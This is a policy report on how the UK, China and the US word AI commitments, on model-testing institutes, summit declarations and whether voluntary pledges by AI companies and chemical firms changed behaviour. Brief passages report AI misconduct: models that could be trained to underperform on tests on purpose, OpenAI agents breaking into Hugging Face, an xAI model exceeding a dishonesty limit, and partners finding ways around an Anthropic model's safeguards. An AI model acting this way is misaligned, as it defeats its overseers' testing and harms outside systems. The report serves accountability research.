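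China does have firm rules on AI. It introduced mandatory labels for AI-generated content at around the same time as the "AI Plus" plan, and the plan refers to the existing system under which companies submit AI services for security assessment and registration. China's binding commitments may therefore lie outside its strategy documents.

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) contains the fewest figures of the three. It recommends improving the financial market for computing power so that start-ups and researchers could buy capacity when they need it or reserve it, instead of signing long contracts, but it sets no date or size for this market. It also recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and weapons.

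| Clause | Number and date | Who measures or tests |
|---|---|---|
| UK, computing power | At least 20 times more by 2030 | The government |
| UK, safety | None | The AI Security Institute tests models |
| China, adoption | Over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030 | Not specified |
| China, safety | None | Not specified |
| US, computing power | None | Not specified |
| US, safety | None | CAISI, with other agencies |

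None of the six clauses includes a penalty or specifies what must happen if the government misses its target or a test finds a dangerous model. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) praised the American clause on evaluations but noted that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

The American plan contains one fairly exact safety clause, which concerns companies that make DNA to order. A customer could ask such a company for part of a dangerous virus, so the plan would require institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The government would enforce this instead of relying on the suppliers' word. An inspector could check whether a university had bought DNA from a company that didn't screen its orders.

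### Institutes that test models

The British institute shows that a vague clause can support concrete work. The government set up its predecessor in 2023 with £100 million, and the institute now has a defined job and a record of published tests, including the one on OpenAI's Astra models. CAISI has also published evaluations, including studies of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and it assessed a third, Kimi K3, jointly with the British institute. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by a Washington research organisation, treats CAISI's evaluations as evidence of a working evaluation programme, but it found no public record of how agencies use the results when they buy software or protect infrastructure.

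Neither institute can make a company act on its findings. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, called the British institute's work invaluable but pointed out that it "is not a regulator". Companies give it access voluntarily. They can withhold a new model from the institute before release or choose not to report an incident to it, and they can release a model even if the institute considers it more dangerous than they do.

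The committee listed ten gaps in British policy. The first is that the government has never defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. More money or staff for the institute would not fill that gap, because its scientists can measure what a model does but have no official limit to compare it with.

### A threshold that only officials can see

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the United States such a limit for cyberattacks. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

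Under the order, the developer doesn't judge its own model, which is a better arrangement than most companies have offered. The order is much weaker on what follows from the test. Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before releasing it to other trusted partners. Because thirty days is the maximum, a developer could offer a single afternoon and still comply. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models, and it creates no right enforceable in court.

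Only someone with the right security clearance could check whether the agency had tested a model and what it had found. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers who knew the questions could train their models to score well on them, or to score badly on purpose, and some of the questions might help an attacker.

Those reasons don't apply to the terms of the framework. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later it was still unpublished. Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing them with foreign governments. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and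 reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Conner's full title calls the framework a de facto licensing system, which suggests that a voluntary scheme can work like a licence. A company that sells to the government, or fears retaliation from it, may feel unable to refuse a request for access. If so, developers could be under pressure that outsiders cannot measure and that officials could apply selectively.

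The administration also used binding powers that summer, but they came from export law. In June it restricted non-Americans' access to an Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways to get around the model's safeguards. This restriction, which the Wilson Center describes as a temporary export control, had an immediate legal effect on a named model. No clause in the strategy or the June order could have had that effect.

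### Who decides that a promise has been delivered

In January 2026 the British government announced that it had met 38 of the plan's 50 recommendations, or 76%. It was marking its own work. The figure came from a public dashboard built by the data science team in the prime minister's office, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

The share of recommendations met varied by subject. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that the government had met only half of those on regulation. For example, it was still working with regulators on a sandbox where companies from different industries could test AI products under supervision.

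Some of the official achievements are also stronger evidence of progress than others. The tenfold increase in public computing power and the use of AI on a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service are concrete changes. Companies have only "pledged" the £68 billion of investment, so some of it may never arrive. The government has designated five AI Growth Zones, areas meant for data centres, which is much easier than building in them.

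An outside assessment can be stricter than a self-assessment and still measure mostly paperwork. The Wilson Center checked the American plan's 103 recommendations against the public record up to 27 August 2026 and sorted them into four groups.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

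The government had made progress on 68% of the plan and finished 7% of it, so supporters and opponents could each cite an accurate figure. The Wilson Center counted a recommendation as completed once an agency had produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a new programme, even if there was no evidence that the output had worked.

The federal government's central purchasing agency set up a toolbox and negotiated access to commercial AI systems, which the Wilson Center considers one of the plan's clearest outputs. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that four agencies, including the central purchasing agency, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

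The audit found no federal market for computing power under the American plan, although a separate programme had given more than 600 research teams access to computers and other resources. On safety, CAISI's evaluations had "moved further", but the clause on DNA orders, which was precise and would have been the easiest safety clause to check, had produced no public result. An older rule already required suppliers to attest that they screened orders, but the audit found no replacement with the enforcement that the plan had called for. Some of this work may be secret, according to the audit.

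### Stanford's count of earlier orders

For Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, published in December 2022, researchers studied two executive orders and a law from 2019 and 2020, all from the first Trump administration. They divided the documents into separate legal requirements and searched the public record for evidence that agencies had met each one. They found such evidence for fewer than 40% of the requirements. One order required agencies to publish plans for how they would regulate AI, and 88% of the agencies examined had not done so.

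As with the scores for the White House pledges, a lack of evidence does not prove that an agency did nothing. But it suggests inaction more strongly here, because a plan that the agency had to publish should be easy to find.

President Biden's October 2023 order, which his successor revoked, gave agencies clearer tasks and deadlines. Stanford HAI recorded in its tracker whether each requirement had a deadline, was open-ended or continued indefinitely, and whether the agency had to report publicly. After 90 days, the White House announced that agencies had completed 29 actions. Stanford HAI matched these to 31 requirements, 21 of which were already due. It verified that 11 of the 21 were fully implemented and eight were in progress, but could not confirm progress on the other two.

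By the researchers' count, agencies had finished 52% of what was due, while the White House described the matching actions as complete. Both accounts could be honest, since an agency may finish an internal document that no outsider can see.

Stanford attributes the improvement over the earlier orders partly to clearer tasks and public accountability. That is plausible, but the comparison is rough because the first study looked back over two or three years at whatever agencies had published, while the 90-day count covered early tasks at a time when the White House was paying close attention.

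A later Stanford HAI study found that 19 of the 24 major agencies required to publish plans for complying with federal AI rules did so on time, and the other five within several weeks. It also found that the plans differed greatly in detail and openness. The deadline got the plans published, but it set no standard for their quality.

### The British law that has not arrived

Before the July 2024 election, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. This promise was more testable than most safety clauses in national strategies because anyone can check whether such a law exists, but it had no deadline. After Labour won, the new government made a weaker commitment in the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative programme, saying it would "seek to establish" appropriate legislation.

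More than two years later, the UK government has not introduced a dedicated AI law. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was still divided in October 2026 over how far any rules should go and which risks they should address.

That same month the government proposed a narrower measure, an extra clause in its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems, wherever the companies are. This power would partly fill one of the committee's ten gaps, the lack of any legal right to examine a model. But ministers would not have to use it, whereas the 2024 promise was to put duties on the companies.

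On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might become harder for people to control and that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government will seek common safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027 before it introduces a domestic law.

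Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC on 6 December that Britain could lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law to regulate frontier AI, and that no country could pass one alone. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that he also opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. Officials similarly worry that the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

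The fear of losing access is reasonable. Meta withheld an image-interpreting model from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation, and Britain is a smaller market. But California, a single state, has enforced a frontier AI law since January, and the companies still operate there. This is evidence against the claim that no country can act alone, although many of the companies are based in California and its law doesn't require outside testing.

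Avoiding legislation does not guarantee access either. The US export restriction in June applied to non-Americans regardless of their countries' laws, and the unpublished US framework may limit what developers can share with the British institute.

Reynolds's argument is also stronger against some duties than others. A company asked to hand over an unreleased model for weeks might decide Britain wasn't worth the delay. It would have much less reason to leave over a duty to report serious incidents, which the committee also wants, because it already has to report them in the EU and California. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee, says Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

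The government has not formally withdrawn the 2024 promise, and the next election is not due until 2029. But the government now makes a domestic law conditional on a global agreement, which depends on other countries and was not a condition in the original promise.

### What governments signed at the summits

Past summits give some idea of what a global agreement might contain. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), an analysis for the research institute Chatham House, argues that the G20 presidency is an opportunity to secure guardrails against losing control of AI, but that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. The two countries have signed AI declarations together more than once, but each declaration required almost nothing of them.

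| Summit | What governments agreed to do | Anything measurable? | Who declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Identify shared risks from frontier AI and develop policies based on them | A further summit in 2024 | None of the 28 countries attending |
| Paris, February 2025 | Promote open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable AI | No target for safety | The United States and the United Kingdom |
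| New Delhi, February 2026 | Widen access to AI and cooperate voluntarily on trustworthy systems | No target for safety | None of the leading AI powers |

The Bletchley declaration was the most focused on catastrophic risk. Its signatories, including the US, China and the EU, recognised that frontier models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They encouraged developers to be transparent about how they tested for such harm, but the text used phrases such as "as appropriate" and let each country choose its own approach. A government could comply without passing a law or testing a model. The summit still had practical results, since the governments commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, and the next summit, in Seoul, produced the company pledge.

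About 60 countries signed the Paris statement, including China and India. The British government refused, partly because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. That was a fair complaint, although Britain had accepted similarly loose language at the Bletchley summit, which it hosted. At the Paris summit, US Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation.

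The United States rejoined the signatories at New Delhi, where more than 80 countries endorsed a declaration built around voluntary initiatives. The wider support did not bring firmer commitments. Outsiders could test a G20 agreement only if it included something these texts lack, such as a shared capability threshold or a deadline for reporting incidents to other governments. A reporting deadline would be easier to negotiate because the major American developers already face such deadlines under California's law.

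## Whether loosely worded pledges changed what companies did

To show that a pledge changed a company's behaviour, a researcher has to establish that the company acted differently after making it and that the pledge caused the difference. The cause is harder to establish, because competition, new laws and public pressure can also lead a company to do what it pledged.

Suppose an AI developer promises in March to watermark its images and starts in June. Anyone can confirm the change by checking images from before and after June, but the promise may not have caused it. The developer's largest customer may have demanded watermarks in April, or a law requiring them may take effect in July. A researcher could compare the developer with similar ones that had the same customers and faced the same law but made no promise. If they also started in June, the promise probably made little difference.

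Most research on AI pledges shows only what companies did, and some of it shows only what they told the public. Researchers scored companies on the White House pledges using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They did not also score them as of June 2023, before the pledges, so a company could earn a point for a bug bounty it had run for years. They also had few non-signatories to compare them with, because most leading American developers had signed.

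Outside assessors might eventually produce better evidence. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover a secure on-site workspace and discussions with employees, so assessors could learn what staff do without relying on what the company publishes. To measure the effect of a new promise, they would also need a record of what the company did before making it.

### The Munich election accord

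In February 2024, a group of technology companies promised at the Munich Security Conference to take "reasonable precautions" against AI-generated fakes meant to trick voters, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The companies noted in the accord, Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), that more than 40 countries were due to vote that year.

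Twenty-seven companies eventually signed, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. They made eight commitments, such as detecting deceptive content, sharing what they learned with each other and teaching the public to recognise fakes. Just Security, a law and policy website, criticised the accord for lacking "concrete benchmarks for progress".

The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, checked a year later what the signatories had reported about their own work. The results appear in Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). The companies had three opportunities to report:

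| Opportunity | Companies that responded |
|---|---|
| Letter from Senator Mark Warner, May 2024 | 85% |
| Progress update on the accord's website, September 2024 | Fewer than half |
| Request from the Brennan Center, December 2024 | 12 of 27 |

Only ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded every time. On average, companies' reports covered about 5.3 of the eight commitments (66.4%).

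The researchers rated each commitment as met, partly met, or not met, and accepted everything the companies told them as true. The study's appendix, the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that a company got "not met" when it provided no information about a commitment. In 65.5% of those cases the company had submitted no report, and in the rest its report left out the commitment. Anthropic, for example, got "not met" for public education because its letter to Warner covered only the other seven commitments.

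Google got two different ratings for public education because it gave more detail in its letter to Warner than in its update for the accord's website. In the update, it mentioned supporting "media literacy efforts" and got "partly met". In the letter, it described election information panels, a €25 million investment in media literacy and support for a fact-checking fund, and got "met". The difference between the ratings does not show whether Google did more for voters after signing.

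The replies are also poor evidence of change. In Amazon's reply to the Brennan Center, Schrantz (2025) described red-teaming, watermarks and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but did not mention elections. Google referred to its existing update on the accord, then listed its work on the White House pledges, which it described as "building on work that we started back in 2014". If Google had been developing these practices for a decade, a list of them in 2025 cannot show what it did because of a pledge.

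The study supports one firm conclusion about conduct, which is that more than half of the signatories did not provide an update for the accord's website, although they had promised transparency to the public. Outsiders can check this without relying on the companies' own accounts.

The study cannot show whether firmer wording led to more action. Some clauses of the accord gave examples that a company "might" follow, while others described specific steps. The researchers judged companies more strictly on the firmer clauses, so a company could have done the same amount of work under both kinds of clause and scored lower where the wording was firm.

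The Brennan Center also notes that there is no direct evidence of AI-generated disinformation changing the outcome of a major election in 2024. This does not show that the accord worked. The companies may have stopped some fakes, but the people making them may also have persuaded few voters or found older methods just as useful.

The Brennan Center wants signatories of any future accord to pay into a common fund for independent audits. The audits would check companies' claims, but they could measure the accord's effect only if they started before the companies signed.

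### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

OpenAI made a much more exact promise in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people and committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem, spread over four years.

OpenAI's 20% pledge was less exact than it looked, because it applied only to computing power the company had already secured. Many people understandably took it to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power. If the company had secured 100 units, it would owe the research 20 units over four years. If it then used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, it would use 1,500 units in total (100 + 200 + 400 + 800), and the promised 20 would be 1.3% of that.

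OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it. Both of its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had already resigned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20%, and that managers had routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

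One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or just 1% to 2% a year at first, with most of the total in the fourth year. In the second case, OpenAI could give the team very little for three years and still keep its promise.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. That summer, a group of senators asked the company whether it would honour the commitment and, if not, what share it was spending (Senator Schatz's office's *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI replied that it was keeping the promise and had always meant the computing power for safety work across the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a similar statement (reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access to its next*).

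| Statement | 20% of what | For what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Computing power secured "to date" | Solving superintelligence alignment | Within four years |
| Reply to senators, 2024 | Computing power it "had secured" | AI safety across the company | Over a "multi-year period" |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | "The computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | No date |

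The original announcement partly supports OpenAI. The company called the new team its "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute", so a small budget for one team does not prove a breach. However, OpenAI also distinguished this research from its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. Counting all safety work toward the 20% makes the promise much easier to keep. OpenAI did not disclose in either of its later statements how much computing power it had used.

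The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI has not missed the deadline yet. An auditor with its records could determine whether it kept the pledge, but first somebody would have to decide what counts as computing power the company had "secured" and which projects count as alignment research.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported on the monitoring that OpenAI introduced for its most capable models in August 2026. That 20% is a share of the work OpenAI monitors, not of the computing power it had secured in 2023, though the two could easily be confused. Altman's wording might allow OpenAI to count the monitoring toward the pledge, but the pledge would still not explain why OpenAI added it. OpenAI did so after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and the company could no longer rule out a Critical rating for a new model.

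OpenAI announced the team and the promise together, so the team's existence isn't evidence that the promise changed anything. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. The fixed share was supposed to protect such work when other projects wanted the same chips, but according to Kahn's sources it didn't. The announcement also advertised jobs, and the 20% may have helped OpenAI recruit researchers, though nobody has measured that effect.

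### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The best causal research on loosely worded pledges comes from outside AI. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that all its members had to adopt.

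King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* describes a programme with more than 100 management practices and no required results. Its pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. A company could comply by redesigning its factories or by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the assessments. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

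There were good reasons to think loosely worded pledges might work. A company that fell behind could be embarrassed in front of its peers, and members could learn better methods from each other. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that one company's accident also damages the others, which gives them a common interest in good behaviour. But because each company benefits from the others' good behaviour, it also has a reason to leave the effort to them. King and Lenox add that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because a careless company that adopts it looks the same from outside as a careful one.

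King and Lenox found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members. In a second analysis, designed to account for differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't, they found no statistically significant effect. They concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit penalties.

Later researchers had doubts about the data. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, point out that few plants changed their membership status, which made the second analysis imprecise. King and Lenox also relied on companies' reports of how much their production had changed, which could be useless because a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report the new level as 0.8, 8 or 80.

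Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore built a new data set of 2,735 plants owned by 1,523 firms, covering 1988 to 2001. They measured pollution per employee and gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. Simple averages made the programme look very successful, with air pollution by this measure falling by 11.8% a year at members' plants and 2.6% at other plants between 1990 and 2000. At those rates, pollution would fall by about 70% in ten years at members' plants and about 23% at the others.

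But the companies that joined may have already differed from those that didn't. A firm that already planned to clean up could join at little extra cost, while a firm with a serious pollution problem might join to get help. The researchers needed to find plants that had joined the programme for reasons unrelated to their pollution.

The researchers used the fact that a firm joins with all of its plants at once. In their example, Dow Chemical faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs the company less, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to enter the programme too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. If pollution at the Louisiana plant then falls compared with similar plants outside the programme, the programme is a more plausible cause. This reasoning assumes that Dow does not use what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana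 plant, and the researchers tested that assumption statistically.

After these corrections, members' plants did no better than comparable plants owned by other firms. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7–9%, enough to offset about a year of the industry's average decline. The lack of improvement held across different measures and periods, but the increase appeared in only some of them.

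In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credits public pressure and more efficient production for most of the large improvement in the industry's raw figures. A defender of Responsible Care replies in the same article that the association had since replaced its old codes and added a security programme with mandatory outside verification. The reply is reasonable for the later programme, which the data do not cover, but it is also a concession that the original version lacked something important.

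Like the company frameworks on AI, Responsible Care in the 1990s let members set their own targets and judge their own progress, with no fixed penalty. But the trade association had about 180 members, while only a few companies build the most capable AI models. King and Lenox cite a theory that small groups cooperate more easily, since one or two members may value the common good enough to do more than their share. AI developers might therefore do better than chemical companies did, but given the chemical evidence, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that a pledge without checks or penalties has worked.

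### When companies follow through

Some voluntary commitments seem to work. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied a programme in which factories commit to policing themselves and report their own violations to the US Environmental Protection Agency. On average, those factories later had fewer abnormal events that caused toxic pollution, according to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008). Regulators also began to scrutinise them less.

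The researchers found strong evidence that factories with clean records improved but no evidence that factories with a history of violations did, a difference the average did not show. A regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of both groups would be making a mistake about the second, because promises were least informative at the factories where they were most needed.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined what made factories keep such commitments. Factories were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were less likely to do so. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement.

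These findings fit the chemical industry's experience. Nobody checked whether Responsible Care members followed its codes, while a regulator could inspect the factories that policed themselves. The research also suggests that the effect of an AI pledge depends on who makes it. A developer that already tests its models carefully may keep a vague promise well, while a careless one may sign the same text without changing what it does.

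G7 and G20 summit commitments offer one way to examine whether precise wording makes promises more likely to be kept, because some are vague and others exact. Researchers at the University of Toronto score members' compliance with a selection of them, from −1 for none to +1 for full. But a higher score for exact commitments would not show that precision caused governments to keep them. Leaders may put dates and numbers on things they already intend to do, and use vague language where they disagree.

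Scoring creates the opposite bias, in favor of vague promises. A government that promised to "promote" safe AI could get full marks for holding a conference, while one that promised to inspect ten models would fail if it inspected six. A fair test would compare vague and exact promises on the same subject that were about equally hard to keep.

### From a vague pledge to a specific policy

The Seoul pledge is the best AI example of a loose promise leading to more detailed ones. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of companies with safety frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. The Seoul deadline fell in February 2025. Meta published its framework a week before the deadline, and xAI dated its draft the day of the deadline. Those dates are hard to explain by competition or public concern, though either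 might have led both companies to write a framework eventually.

That is moderately strong evidence that the pledge affected when some companies published. It does not apply to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published their policies months before the Seoul summit. Their policies may instead have influenced the pledge, since it called for every signatory to set the kind of thresholds those two companies had already written.

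The EU's AI Act is the most plausible alternative explanation for the rest of the frameworks. In early 2025, developers knew that the Act's duties for the most capable models would begin that August, and experts were drafting a code of practice that would require frameworks. A company that wanted to sell in Europe therefore had a reason to write one even without the Seoul pledge. Eight of the twenty signatories published no framework for severe risks, so the pledge alone was not enough to make companies publish one.

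It is much harder to show that the policies then changed how companies treated their models. Anthropic's activation of its ASL-3 protections is the best evidence, because the person who later rewrote the policy says the company would not have achieved the same resistance to misuse without the policy. But Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all strengthened their safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that new models would help people make biological weapons. All three had frameworks, but their models were also becoming more dangerous, and fear of being blamed for an attack could have produced the same safeguards.

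To separate these causes, a researcher would need a developer with an equally capable model and no framework. xAI comes closest, since it had only a draft framework when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. But it published no model card until August, so outsiders had no official account of the safeguards in place at launch.

### From company policy to law

The evidence that company policies shaped legislation is stronger, because it is in the legal texts. As Stelling and colleagues point out, both California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice require developers to supply a framework, a kind of document that companies had invented. Lawmakers chose to build on what the companies were already doing rather than write a list of compulsory tests or require a licence for each model.

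The policies probably had more influence on what California's law required than on whether the state passed one. Legislators had already passed a stricter bill in 2024, before most of the frameworks existed, but the governor vetoed it. More capable models and public concern gave them reasons to try again.

Loosely worded pledges may also have weakened the law, because companies can use voluntary commitments to argue that strict rules are unnecessary. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study of the chemical association's internal documents, which concluded that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to prevent regulation. They also describe a theory in which some companies keep voluntary promises to avoid strict regulation, which would cost them more.

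SB 53 partly fits this pattern, since it enforces each company's own framework and sets no standard for what the framework must promise. But lobbying and the governor's earlier objections could explain this design even if the frameworks had no influence, and nobody has shown how much each contributed.

### Loosening a rule once it binds

Anthropic removed its promise to pause when its leaders saw a reasonable chance that a model would soon trigger it. xAI set two numerical limits in August 2025 and removed both by June 2026. OpenAI described its computing pledge in broader terms after former employees complained that the company had not provided the promised resources. In each case, a fairly specific promise became looser once keeping it was expensive or someone could point to a possible breach.

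The causal evidence is good for Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of its policy, acknowledged that the old version could soon have forced a long pause, and he had little reason to invent this because it makes the company look less reliable. The evidence about xAI is weaker because it is mostly about timing. One of xAI's models had exceeded the dishonesty limit before the company removed that limit.

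Companies would say they revise their rules because they learn more. Some old clauses were poor, such as xAI's use of a general honesty test to measure the danger of losing control of a model. Stelling and colleagues warn that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a weaker promise. Anthropic also blames competition, and both explanations can be true. A promise to pause harms a company far more if its rivals keep going.

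The pattern could also be partly an illusion, because outsiders can see when a company deletes a number but not when it quietly relaxes its reading of a vague word. Even if companies loosened vague rules just as often as specific ones, nearly all the known examples would still involve specific ones.

There are exceptions. OpenAI's instruction to halt development was still in place when GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level, and the company partly followed it. Anthropic made its threshold for novel biological weapons more specific in 2026, as its models became more capable.

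A researcher could test the pattern by listing every specific clause in the twelve frameworks and recording whether a model had come close to triggering it. If companies loosened the nearly triggered clauses more often than equally specific ones that no model had approached, the burden of compliance would be a likely cause. Old versions of most frameworks are public, so much of the evidence already exists. The hardest part would be finding out how close each model had come, because companies often disclose this only in general terms.
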